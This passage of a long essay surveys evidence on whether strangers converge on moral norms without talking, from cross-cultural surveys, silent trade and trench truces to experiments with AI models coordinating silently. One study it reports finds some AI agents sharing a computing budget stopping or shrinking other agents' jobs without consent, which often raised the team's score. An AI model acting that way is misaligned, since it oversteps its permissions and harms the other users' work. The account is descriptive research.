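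The coders defined dividing a disputed resource much more narrowly, counting only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. The third reader had at first included 148 paragraphs about sharing in general, which Curry and Mullins left out because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all. The third reader and Curry and Mullins initially agreed on only 22 paragraphs, and Curry and Mullins had marked another 37 that the third reader had not. Keeping every paragraph that either side marked would have given 207, nearly as many as for property. The 15 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that people care less about sharing than about ownership.

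The method was also better at finding approval or disapproval than indifference. Curry and colleagues' supplement says the keyword search for property combined words such as "steal", "thief" and "own" with words such as "moral", "virtue" and "blame". A description of people who borrow each other's tools without asking, and without anyone minding, might contain none of these words. Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed any explicit indifference and saw none. *Gods are watching and so what?*, which concerns belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, warns that studies of coded ethnographies generally suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories.

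In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with the seven behaviours. They again found most of the seven in most societies. This makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual, but readers can't tell from word counts whether a ban on theft protects outsiders, or who may own a spring.

### Where harm fits in

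The seven behaviours do not include refraining from violence. In a comment published with the 2019 article, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that if you walked up to someone in any community and punched them in the face, "you will have a lot to answer to". Bloom thought a rule against hitting might be closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for possessions, partly because even the youngest babies researchers can test object to hitting.

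Curry and colleagues replied that harm is not a separate moral category. They predict that people will condemn harm that undermines cooperation, such as battery, and approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment or self-defence. They expect people to regard harm as morally neutral when one side can gain only if the other loses, as in some conflicts between groups.

If Curry and colleagues are right, the universal rule is only against attacking people with whom one cooperates, not against attacking others in general. It would not cover two groups meeting for the first time at a spring, because they are not yet cooperating. The survey does not show whether Bloom or Curry and colleagues are right, because the coders did not record attitudes to unprovoked violence. They did count approval of revenge as approval of reciprocity, and praise for courage in battle as praise for bravery, so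 a society that admired its raiders would have added to the evidence of agreement.

Older surveys give some support to both sides. The anthropologist Edvard Westermarck concluded in 1906 that people everywhere prohibit homicide and theft. But societies disagree about retaliation, which the truce in the raiding game depended on. Curry and colleagues cite one survey in which 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a victim's relatives as legitimate, and 38 of those treated it as a duty. An outsider who accidentally injured someone could not tell from human nature alone whether to expect a feud.

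### What else the critics said

Bloom also asked what would count against the theory. Some of his utilitarian friends deny that family ties have any special moral weight, and some anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for societies that held such views and found none, so the views are probably outliers. That is a fair answer about whole societies, but these utilitarians and anarchists show that individuals can reason their way out of at least two of the seven rules.

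Other objections concerned rules that seem to have little to do with cooperation. Bloom mentioned rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mentioned the Indian ban on killing cows, which they said had led to overgrazing and hunger. Curry and colleagues suggested that people might treat the cow as a member of the family or a symbol of the group, that infidelity breaks a kind of contract, and that a corpse can spread disease.

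Each of these explanations might be true, but together they make it hard to think of a rule that would not qualify. The philosopher David Wong made the related criticism that "cooperation" may be too vague to determine which behaviour suits which conditions. He also doubted that every conflict between values has one correct resolution. According to the *Analects*, Confucius thought that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

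Smith and Kurzban described an experiment that bears more directly on dividing the water. Two people earned money together, and one did three times as much work as the other. The one who did more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the other thought an equal division was fairer. Curry and colleagues accepted this result and said their theory predicts it, because people who can choose between several cooperative arrangements will prefer the one that benefits them most.

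### How much societies vary

Curry and colleagues concluded that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong". They have a good case against Locke, who thought that nearly every moral principle was despised somewhere. Prinz's view is harder to dismiss, because a survey that measures only whether people approve of property cannot show that they follow the same rules about it.

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly people hold their values by asking 3,902 people in 19 countries to rate from 1 to 5 how well moral statements described them. Average scores for purity ranged from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt. An example of a purity rule, from earlier research among Brahmins in India, is that a son must not eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. *Universality and Cultural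 Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews studies in which people in India and Brazil treated many things as moral questions that Americans considered matters of convention or personal choice.

Earlier versions of the questionnaire had a single scale for fairness, which Atari and colleagues divided into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what their efforts deserve). The average score for proportionality was higher in all 19 countries, by between 0.57 points in Switzerland and 1.24 in Nigeria. This may mean that people generally prefer rewarding work to sharing equally, which would help the southerners who lined the basin with stones. But the two scales use different statements, so their scores may not be directly comparable. The equality scores also correlated with support for redistributing wealth, which differs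 from dividing a pool that two groups have just reached. The questionnaire also has no scale for property.

People can also hold the same values but differ in which ones tend to go together. In the United States, those who cared most about equality also tended to care about preventing suffering, while loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality formed a second cluster. Atari and colleagues found a similar division in only two of the 19 countries, Ireland and New Zealand.

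Norms can change within a generation, too. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it was to do 15 things, such as singing, arguing or eating, in ten situations, such as a funeral or a bus. In the 26 societies with comparable answers from twenty years earlier, norms had generally become more permissive, though stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Societies that gave more weight to protecting individuals than to loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that would bother others in a particular situation.

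These societies are changing in the same direction and might be converging, but they trade, travel and watch each other's films, so any convergence is happening with communication between them. More than half of the participants were students, who may be more alike across societies than the wider populations are.

The largest recent study, *Homo cooperans* (2026), tested behaviour instead of opinions. It paired each of 101,123 people in 125 countries with a stranger from their own country. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others' willingness to cooperate* (2026) explains that each person could take $100, or cooperate and take $70. If both cooperated, the researchers would donate $400 to fighting climate change. About 69 per cent cooperated, but people expected only 47 per cent to do so.

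Cooperating costs a player $30 whatever the other does. If p is the chance that the other cooperates and v is what a donated dollar is worth to the player, cooperating is better when

400pv > 30.

For cooperation to be worthwhile, a donated dollar must be worth about 16 cents to the player at the expected rate of 47 per cent, and about 11 cents at the actual rate of 69 per cent. Many people could therefore have cooperated because they cared a little about the climate, without following any norm.

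People who expected others to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves in Finland, but the effect was much smaller in Egypt. Norms depend partly on such expectations, so cooperation may be closer to a norm in Finland than in Egypt. Populations that behave alike for different reasons might respond differently if cooperation began to fail.

### Galton's problem

Even complete agreement between societies could come from common descent or from copying neighbours. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton.

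One way to estimate the damage is to work out how many independent societies would give as much information as the related ones. If n societies resemble each other with a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Suppose a sample of 60 societies consists of six families of ten. If the correlation is 0.5 within each family and zero between families, each family provides about as much information as 1.8 independent societies, and the whole sample about as much as 11. A sample of 60 societies from 60 unrelated families would provide 60 independent observations.

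Societies can share moral rules because of links between them, so Curry and colleagues used a worldwide sample designed to reduce this problem. They acknowledge that the sample does not remove it, and recommend statistical methods that allow for such links. Contact between societies makes the evidence on property especially hard to interpret, because half of their sources date from 1967 or later, by which time missionaries and colonial courts had been teaching people in much of the world not to steal.

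Even 60 societies that had never influenced one another would all be human. Their members would have the same kind of brain, depend on adults for years as children, and perhaps share the endowment effect that Gintis thinks evolution gave us. Some rules may also be older than the migrations that separated human populations, in which case every society could have inherited them.

This shared inheritance is part of the subject when the question is about human societies, but it means that those societies are not independent evidence about intelligent beings in general. If it produced a correlation of 0.5 between any two societies, 60 societies would be equivalent to 1.97 independent observations and 256 societies to 1.99, and no number of societies would bring the total above 2. I made up the figure of 0.5 for illustration. No survey of humans could supply the true figure, because whatever all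 humans inherit is the same in every society.

### From humans to other minds

We would expect a rule to be universal among humans if any intelligent beings facing the same problem would adopt it, but also if it came from something peculiar to humans. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and that the rule would be universal among humans with a probability of 90 per cent under the first and 80 per cent under the second. Finding that the rule is universal raises the probability of the first explanation only from 50 to 53 per cent, while finding that it is not universal lowers it to 33 per cent.

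We can learn more about other minds from human disagreement than from human agreement. People with the same senses and similar childhoods differ over whether a killing requires revenge and whether anyone can own land. Beings who shared neither with us would probably not all agree on these questions either.

Curry and colleagues derived the seven behaviours from problems of cooperation before looking for them, so they offer an explanation as well as a count. If the explanation is correct, we can ask which of those problems another species would have. Natural selection favours helping relatives because relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a being that did not reproduce might have no reason to put family first. Deference to superiors could settle disputes only among beings that differed in strength or rank and could recognise the difference.

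Rules about possession and division depend less on human biology, because they require only that two parties want the same thing and that fighting over it is harmful. Animal contests, in which residents have an advantage, also provide some evidence for possession rules, though it is imperfect. Those species are much more distantly related to one another than any two human societies are, so studying a new species would probably teach us more than studying another 196 societies.

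## How human groups have treated strangers they could not talk to

A society can condemn theft among its own members and still rob outsiders who arrive. To find out whether people respect strangers' goods and lives without an agreement, we need cases in which the groups shared no language, court or ruler. Few such cases are well documented, and the most famous one may never have happened.

### Trade without meeting

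About 2,500 years ago, Herodotus, in *Histories*, wrote down a story that the Carthaginians told about trading with a people on the African coast beyond Gibraltar. The trade went as follows:

1. The sailors lay out their cargo on the beach, go back to their ships and light a smoky fire.
2. The local people see the smoke, put down gold to pay for the cargo, and withdraw.
3. The sailors come ashore and look at the gold. If they think it is enough, they take it and leave.
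4. If not, they return to their ships and wait while the local people add more gold.

The sailors do not touch the gold until it matches the value of the cargo, and the local people do not touch the cargo until the sailors have taken the gold. Later writers called this silent trade.

Both sides do better by trading honestly if the ships are likely enough to return. Suppose each side gives up goods worth 4 to it and receives goods worth 10, a gain of 6 per voyage. Sailors who took the gold and reloaded their cargo would gain 10, but would find nobody willing to trade next time. With δ defined as in the raiding game, but for voyages instead of days, honest trade is worth 6/(1 − δ), which is at least 10 when δ is 0.4 or more. The local people face the same choice when they find the cargo unguarded. If a ship had only a one-in-three chance of coming back, each side would do better to take everything.

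Travellers reported similar customs in many other places, but the details varied. *Silent trade with outsiders* (Woodburn 2016) collects accounts involving hunter-gatherers. In Sumatra, Malay traders reportedly beat a gong to announce themselves to the Kubu, who laid out forest produce and hid. If the Kubu thought the trader had offered too little in return, they set aside part of their produce to take back. In northern Luzon, lowlanders said that they left clothes and rice at the edge of the forest, and that the Negritos came at night with beeswax or rattan and set aside the things they wanted. Setting goods aside meant withdrawing them in Sumatra but choosing them in Luzon, so a trader who knew only one custom could have ruined a bargain in the other place by an honest mistake.

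Historians doubt many of these stories. In *Comércio mudo* (2020), an updated translation of his English article *Silent Trade* (1974), the historian Paulo Fernando de Moraes Farias argues that writers on West Africa copied the story from one another. He finds Herodotus's version improbable because the Carthaginians kept their sources of precious metal secret. The thirteenth-century writer Yāqūt, who never visited West Africa, described merchants who beat drums, left their goods and withdrew. But he also wrote that they first hired brokers in Ghana, who would have been useless if the sellers never appeared or spoke. Farias thinks that African traders probably spread such stories to mislead competitors. The 1974 article also cites an earlier historian's remark that traders elsewhere overcame language barriers with signs and a general wish to understand each other.

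Woodburn accepts that Farias may be right about West Africa, but thinks some of the hunter-gatherer cases are probably real. Many of the accounts concern farmers and the hunters who lived near them, which would be hard to explain if writers had merely copied Herodotus. The Wanahoza, nomadic potters in Tanzania, confirmed to one visitor that they traded in this way and said that nobody had ever swindled them, but the Bacwa of central Africa denied their neighbours' story that they had done so. Woodburn found almost no eyewitness accounts, and suspects that farmers exaggerated to make the hunters seem more alien.

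Even in the real cases, the two groups may have been able to talk. Robert Knox, a captive in seventeenth-century Ceylon, wrote that the Veddas spoke Sinhalese. He had heard that some of them hung meat in a smith's shop at night, with a leaf cut to the shape of the arrows they wanted. If the smith made the arrows, they brought him more meat. If he did not, they would shoot at him some night. The leaf was plainly a message, and if the smith made the arrows only out of fear, he was yielding to the Veddas' power rather than following a norm.

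Fear also explains much of the silence. In Woodburn's accounts, the hunters insisted on keeping apart and the farmers never did. The hunters had reason to fear slavery, violence and, as Woodburn later added, disease. He thinks silent trade shows that the two sides trusted each other slightly, since they would seldom have risked their goods without any trust and would have met if they had trusted each other more.

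Not every pair of wary groups discovered silent trade. Brazilian expeditions hung up beads and machetes in the forest to make peaceful contact with isolated peoples, and this sometimes worked. But an anthropologist whom Woodburn consulted said that forest groups hostile to one another did not use the method among themselves. This counts against the idea that strangers anywhere would arrive at silent trade.

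### Truces in the trenches

There is much better evidence for the truces of the First World War, because many soldiers described them. Along parts of the Western Front, soldiers avoided hurting the enemy as long as the enemy did the same, a policy they called "live and let live". The sociologist Tony Ashworth studied diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod used this work in *The Evolution of Cooperation* to test his theory of repeated games.

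Axelrod treats two battalions facing each other as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like the groups in the raiding game. On any given day, each side had a reason to shoot to kill, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous in a later battle. But the battalions stayed opposite each other long enough for either to retaliate if the other did so.

Soldiers arranged some early truces by shouting or signalling, until commanders began to punish them for it. Other truces started without any message. In November 1914, one British soldier noticed that it was quiet when the rations came up after dark, and supposed that the enemy was fetching food too. After a couple of quiet nights, the ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back. Heavy rain also stopped the fighting in places, and sometimes neither side resumed it when the weather improved.

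These first quiet nights are probably the closest example from the trenches of convergence without communication. They depended on the two armies having similar needs at the same time of day, and agents with different bodies might not have such matching needs.

Once a truce had begun, the soldiers used their weapons to send messages. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show that they were not holding back out of weakness. One British gun fired at the same target at seven every evening, so reliably that a German soldier said you could set your watch by it. This shelling looked aggressive to headquarters, but the enemy could tell from it when and where to take cover.

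Soldiers often punished a breach by firing two or three shots for every one they had received, which could have turned an accident into an endless exchange. Axelrod suggests that such exchanges usually died down, partly because many shots missed. Suppose each side fired three shots in reply to every harmful one. If a quarter of all shots did harm, each harmful shot would lead to an average of 0.75 more, and one accident would result in about four harmful shots in total. If half did harm, each harmful shot would lead to an average of 1.5 more, and the exchange would tend to grow. A truce between strangers might therefore depend on the accuracy of their weapons as well as on their intentions.

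The truces were hardest to maintain with artillerymen, who were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry and so had less reason to hold their fire. Infantrymen gave the artillerymen treats and asked new artillery observers not to start trouble.

Commanders on both sides wanted to end the truces, but they couldn't easily tell whether soldiers were aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land. Headquarters also ordered parties of ten to 200 men to raid enemy trenches. Nobody could fake a raid, because it produced either prisoners or casualties. After a raid, neither side knew when the next would come. According to Axelrod, the raids destroyed the truces, though the British high command had begun them partly to show the French that it was doing its share.

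Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, object that Axelrod's game leaves out most of what needs explaining about truces in the First World War trenches. Ashworth estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time. They occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, and most of the front was not at peace even before raiding increased. The game does not explain why some stretches were quiet and others were not. If peace and constant fighting are both equilibria, the game alone cannot determine which will occur.

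The soldiers also had advantages that complete strangers would lack. They came from neighbouring countries, recognised each other's weapons and celebrated Christmas. About every eight days a fresh battalion took over a trench, and the men who were leaving explained the local understandings. The newcomers therefore learned those rules from their own side rather than converging on them independently.

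### War between small societies

The soldiers were under orders to attack. Small societies can decide for themselves whether to fight their neighbours, and researchers disagree about how often they fight.

Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, examined 148 lethal events in 21 societies of nomadic hunter-gatherers and attributed almost two-thirds of the events to accidents, family disputes and other causes they did not count as war. Lone individuals committed more than half of the killings. Fry and Söderberg concluded that war made up only a minority of lethal violence in these societies, and presented this as evidence against the economist Samuel Bowles, who they said had claimed that war was prevalent among such peoples. Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that he had been answering a different question and had not made the claims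 they attributed to him.

The share of killings that happen in war is different from the risk of dying in war. If two societies were the same size and a third of the killings in each happened in war, but the first had three killings and the second had 30, the risk of dying in war would be ten times as high in the second.

The proportion also doesn't measure how dangerous it is to meet a stranger. Suppose that members of a person's own group account for 95 per cent of the person's encounters and two-thirds of the killings. Outsiders would then account for 5 per cent of encounters and a third of the killings, so an encounter with an outsider would be 9.5 times as dangerous as one with a group member. These figures are invented, but they show that Fry and Söderberg could be right about war and people could still have good reason to fear strangers.

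Carol and Melvin Ember, in *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992), compared 186 mostly preindustrial societies and linked war mainly to fear of unpredictable natural disasters and, to a lesser extent, to mistrust of others. Groups that depend on a single spring in dry country would have reason for both. Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argued in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers* (2012) that evolution may have favoured killing members of neighbouring groups when it was safe to do so. If so, equally strong groups stay at peace largely because attacking is dangerous.

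Scientific American's *New Study of Foragers Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots* lists the Hadza and the Vedda among the 21 societies. Both also appear in Woodburn's accounts of silent trade. One of the first Europeans to describe the Hadza wrote that they had fought their farming neighbours until elephants became scarce, and that silent trade followed. The Hadza and their neighbours could therefore fight in one period and trade in another, depending on what they stood to gain.

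### Neighbours who do not fight

Some neighbouring societies have kept the peace for generations. Fry, Souillac and colleagues (2021), in *Societies within peace systems avoid war and build positive intergroup relationships*, found 16 well-documented groups of neighbours that did not make war on one another, and compared them with 30 cases chosen at random from a worldwide sample. The peaceful groups scored higher on six of eight features that the researchers had expected to matter:

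- a common identity;
- friendly connections;
- dependence on one another;
- values and norms opposed to war;
- rituals and symbols of peace;
- leaders who worked for peace.

They did not score significantly higher on shared governing institutions or on peaceful ways of managing conflict.

A computer analysis ranked norms against war as the most important feature. This does not show that the norms came first, because societies that have long been at peace may come to disapprove of war. The 16 cases also do not show how common peace is, because the researchers sought them out.

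The ten tribes of Brazil's Upper Xingu region are the most relevant case. They live in peace although they belong to four language groups, so peace does not require a common language. But they trade, marry one another and hold ceremonies together, which gives them plenty of other ways to communicate. The original five nations of the Iroquois Confederacy fought constant feuds and wars until they made peace by talking, through a council of chiefs formed to settle disputes.

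Peace among neighbours may also exclude outsiders. Fry and colleagues count the United States since 1865 as a peaceful system because its states have not fought each other, but the country has fought many wars abroad.

### Distant wrongs and shares for strangers

People may also care less about a wrong when it happens far away. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and two Californian cities. The stories were about men who did things such as steal a stranger's money, beat a wife or cheat a stranger at a market. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated it again as if a local authority had said it was "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, and as if it had happened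 far away in another society.

At first, about 95 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "extremely bad". In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely when they were distant in time or place, though they still did not find them acceptable. Approval by an authority clearly softened judgements in four of the societies. Judgements changed most among the Ukrainian villagers and least among the Fijian villagers, with the Californians in between.

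Fessler and colleagues think people evolved to condemn wrongs mainly when doing so would help them among their neighbours. Distant wrongdoers are also difficult to punish. If they are right, a group that robs strangers in a remote valley has less to fear from public opinion at home. But the experiment did not test this directly, because none of its stories involved members of the participants' own group attacking outsiders. The participants also condemned theft from a stranger when it happened nearby, so their concern was not confined to people they knew.

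In *Universalism*, the economists Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022) asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary $1,000, or its local equivalent, between two other people. In some questions, one was a friend, relative or other member of the respondent's own group, and the other was a stranger from the same country. In another, one was a stranger from the respondent's country, and the other was a stranger from anywhere in the world. About 26 per cent of respondents always divided the money equally, while 17 per cent gave the less connected person a fifth or less. That person's average share ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia.

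When the researchers asked other participants to do what they considered morally right, the answers were almost the same. Many people therefore favour their own group because they think they should, not because they fail to follow a rule of equal treatment. The researchers also found tentative evidence that living under democracy makes people treat strangers more equally, so these attitudes can change with a society's institutions.

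Giving a stranger a smaller share of a gift is not the same as robbing one, but the same preferences could lead the two groups at the spring to claim more water than there is. If each group thought that strangers deserved 26 per cent of the water, each would claim 74 per cent, and their claims would total 148 per cent. Even at Ethiopia's 46 per cent, they would total 108 per cent.

### What makes groups hold back

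People sometimes avoid strangers out of fear, so a lack of attacks does not show that non-aggression is their default norm. The Kubu, for example, reportedly dropped everything and fled if they met an outsider in the forest. Two groups that avoid each other out of fear will seem peaceful, but they may fight once they need the same water.

Groups seem to show restraint under conditions like those of the repeated game, when they expect to meet again and each can hurt the other or withhold something the other wants. The trench truces met both conditions, and were weakest among the gunners, whom the enemy could not easily reach. Weaker groups could sometimes make up for their lack of strength, as the Kubu did, by controlling goods that their neighbours wanted and staying out of sight. But a stronger group that could seize those goods, or expected never to return, would have less reason to hold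 back. This evidence therefore supports a norm of non-aggression under certain conditions, rather than a general rule against attacking outsiders.

Silent trade is weak evidence that strangers can converge on norms without communication. Traders signaled with smoke, gongs and an evening gun, and people learned what these signals meant by using them. To test whether strangers already share a norm, we would need to know what happened the first time a crew left its cargo on an unfamiliar beach, but Herodotus described only how the trade worked once both sides knew what to do.

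## What AI models do when they must coordinate without talking

Researchers can arrange as many first meetings between AI models as they like and ensure that no messages pass between them, whereas nobody recorded the first time a crew left its cargo on an unfamiliar beach. What researchers can learn about convergence from these meetings depends on where the models got their expectations.

### Matching a partner's choice

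In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the lists from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments and the same three tasks of picking, guessing and coordinating. The main results cover seven models from 2024 and 2025 that anyone can download.

Aharon and colleagues multiplied the coordination index by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a list of five scores 5. The table gives average scores for people and two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, with each family matched against itself.

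| | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family matched each other about as well as people did, or better. Mixed groups of models matched less often, and people trying to coordinate did clearly better than these groups on the Nottingham lists. But people rarely matched unless they were trying to, while models matched almost as often when choosing without trying to coordinate. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar habits, with little reasoning about the partner.

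The models did badly on some lists where culture made one answer obvious to people. Given five times of the week, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida and the models tended to choose whichever came first. When a prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They then matched one another about as often as people match one another, but a model that chose Ontario would still fail to match a person who chose Florida.

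Models had similar trouble with numbers. People trying to guess a partner's choice among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly named 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, whose reasoning length can be adjusted, sometimes scored lower when it reasoned for longer. It often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first item anyway, a strategy that works only if the partner sees the list in the same order.

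Telling the models in a prompt that they and their partner came from Amsterdam or Nottingham raised agreement. Qwen's score for coordinating on the Amsterdam lists rose from 1.92 to 2.80. This is useful for building AI systems that work with people, but the result is less relevant to very different agents because the prompt gave every model the same culture to draw on.

Aharon and colleagues also mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's. The mixed group's coordination score was lower than that of people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

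### Giving each disc to the nearer player

The same researchers tested GPT-oss on a version of the bargaining table. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. An earlier study had recorded students' choices, so Aharon and colleagues could calculate how various first players would have done against those students.

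| First player | First player's payoff | Students' payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

When both players claimed every disc, each lost 20.8. This was a fifth of the discs' total value, so the discs were worth 104 altogether. Two students together got about half of that total, GPT-oss and a student got 58 per cent, and the nearness program and a student got 63 per cent.

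The basic prompt gave GPT-oss the coordinates of the discs and players but did not tell it to consider distance, yet the model's results came closest to those of the nearness program. This is fairly good evidence that a nearness rule helps strangers divide things without talking, and that a language model can find something like it. However, the prompt named the game, and the model may have learned how people play it from human writing.

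The results do not show that the nearness rule is self-enforcing. A first player who claimed everything earned 37.5, more than the 31.7 from following the rule, because the students' choices were already recorded and could not change in response. Llama and Qwen models also kept slightly more for themselves than GPT-oss did, and earned slightly more.

### Sharing a resource

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different user. In one task, 4 to 16 agents ran jobs for researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all of them. The table shows what share of the best possible result two of Anthropic's models achieved.

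| | One agent serving everyone | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Agents without a message channel did much better at booking urgent patients into a full clinic. Four of the five models tested did at least as well at this task without messages as with them. But the agents could read and write shared patient notes, so they could still communicate.

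The computing task also tested something like respect for possession, because stopping another agent's job frees part of the budget. In teams that could exchange messages, OpenAI's GPT models and Qwen stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to judge consent and did not check its judgements against people's, so the exact figures may be off, but the models still differed widely in whether they left other agents' jobs alone. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an agent that cared only about the total score might not adopt the norm.

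Agents that think alike can also do worse as a group when they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two servers without exchanging messages. At the last decision, nine jobs remained. One server could finish six and the other two, and all the agents saw the same evidence that the larger server had recovered from a failure. When they also knew that a recovery would last, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the larger server in all 24 trials, so only six jobs finished and the smaller server went unused.

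If each agent had independently chosen the larger server three times out of four, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished. Any one of the nine could also have raised its chance of success from 6/9 to certainty by switching alone to the smaller server. In further tests, Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents in a group either identical or different numbers, with no instructions for using them. With different numbers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and finished more jobs.

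Superrational cooperation depends on agents reasoning similarly, but here that was a handicap because the agents needed to make different choices. For example, two like-minded groups at a spring with a large pool and a small one might both go to the large pool, unless they could see some difference between the two groups.

### Models' views on cosmic norms

Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent AI might be able to discover the norms of a cosmic host. The March 2026 forum analysis that proposed five minimal norms also reported early tests of what current models would choose. Models from different companies had distinct leanings. A fuller follow-up, *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, used 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, a model chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following whatever the cosmic norms might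 be.

Without further guidance, Claude models leaned towards human welfare, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 leaned towards reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to follow cosmic norms, but it put them first only 18 per cent of the time and last 66 per cent. The other models nearly always put them last.

The models then read a set of principles written as if the cosmic host were 90 per cent likely to exist. The share of first choices that went to cosmic norms rose by 17 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Another version left out aliens and simulations and kept only reasoning about which policies agents in general should adopt. This moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, so it was probably responding to more than the cosmic vocabulary. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose cosmic norms less often even before reading any principles, and was closer to the other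 companies' models.

The principles also changed how some models answered questions like Newcomb's problem. Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory and GPT-5.1 moved 6, while one version of the open model OLMo moved towards causal decision theory. Models that disagree about decision theory would have trouble cooperating on evidential grounds.

In long conversations about the cosmic host, models tended to favour restraint, such as not broadcasting and not expanding aggressively. But they were exchanging messages, and they mostly justified restraint by what would help human civilisation survive. Most of the scenario results rest on three runs, so I would not put much weight on the exact percentages. The models did not independently arrive at Bostrom's norms, and most had to be pushed even to consider them.

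### How similar their answers and values are

Models often give the same answer even when nothing rewards them for agreeing. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty labs for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as naming a tree. About 95 per cent of the answers for a tree were "oak", compared with 31 per cent of people's first answers in an earlier study. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time, so two answers drawn at random would both be "serendipity" about 21 per cent of the time.

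The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. Models that did not give the most common answer tended to agree on the same alternative. For example, 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup were "mustard".

Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas passed the earlier paper's similarity test because they answered the same question. Pairs in the original data passed two to three times as often, so sharing a question did not explain all of the similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models and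 found that their answers were more alike in meaning than in wording.

The evidence on whether models share values is mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* makes models choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, and Parikh cites it as finding that models rank these almost identically. But in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four companies more than 300,000 cases in which two good values conflicted, and the models' responses diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini tended to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency.

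Zhang and colleagues designed their cases to provoke disagreement, so their figures do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. The models' disagreements resemble those among human societies, which mostly approve of the same things but rank them differently. For example, two models could both value property and saving lives but disagree about who should get the last of the water.

### The common teacher

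Developers train different language models on much of the same human writing. Agreement between the models is therefore only weak evidence that very different agents would converge.

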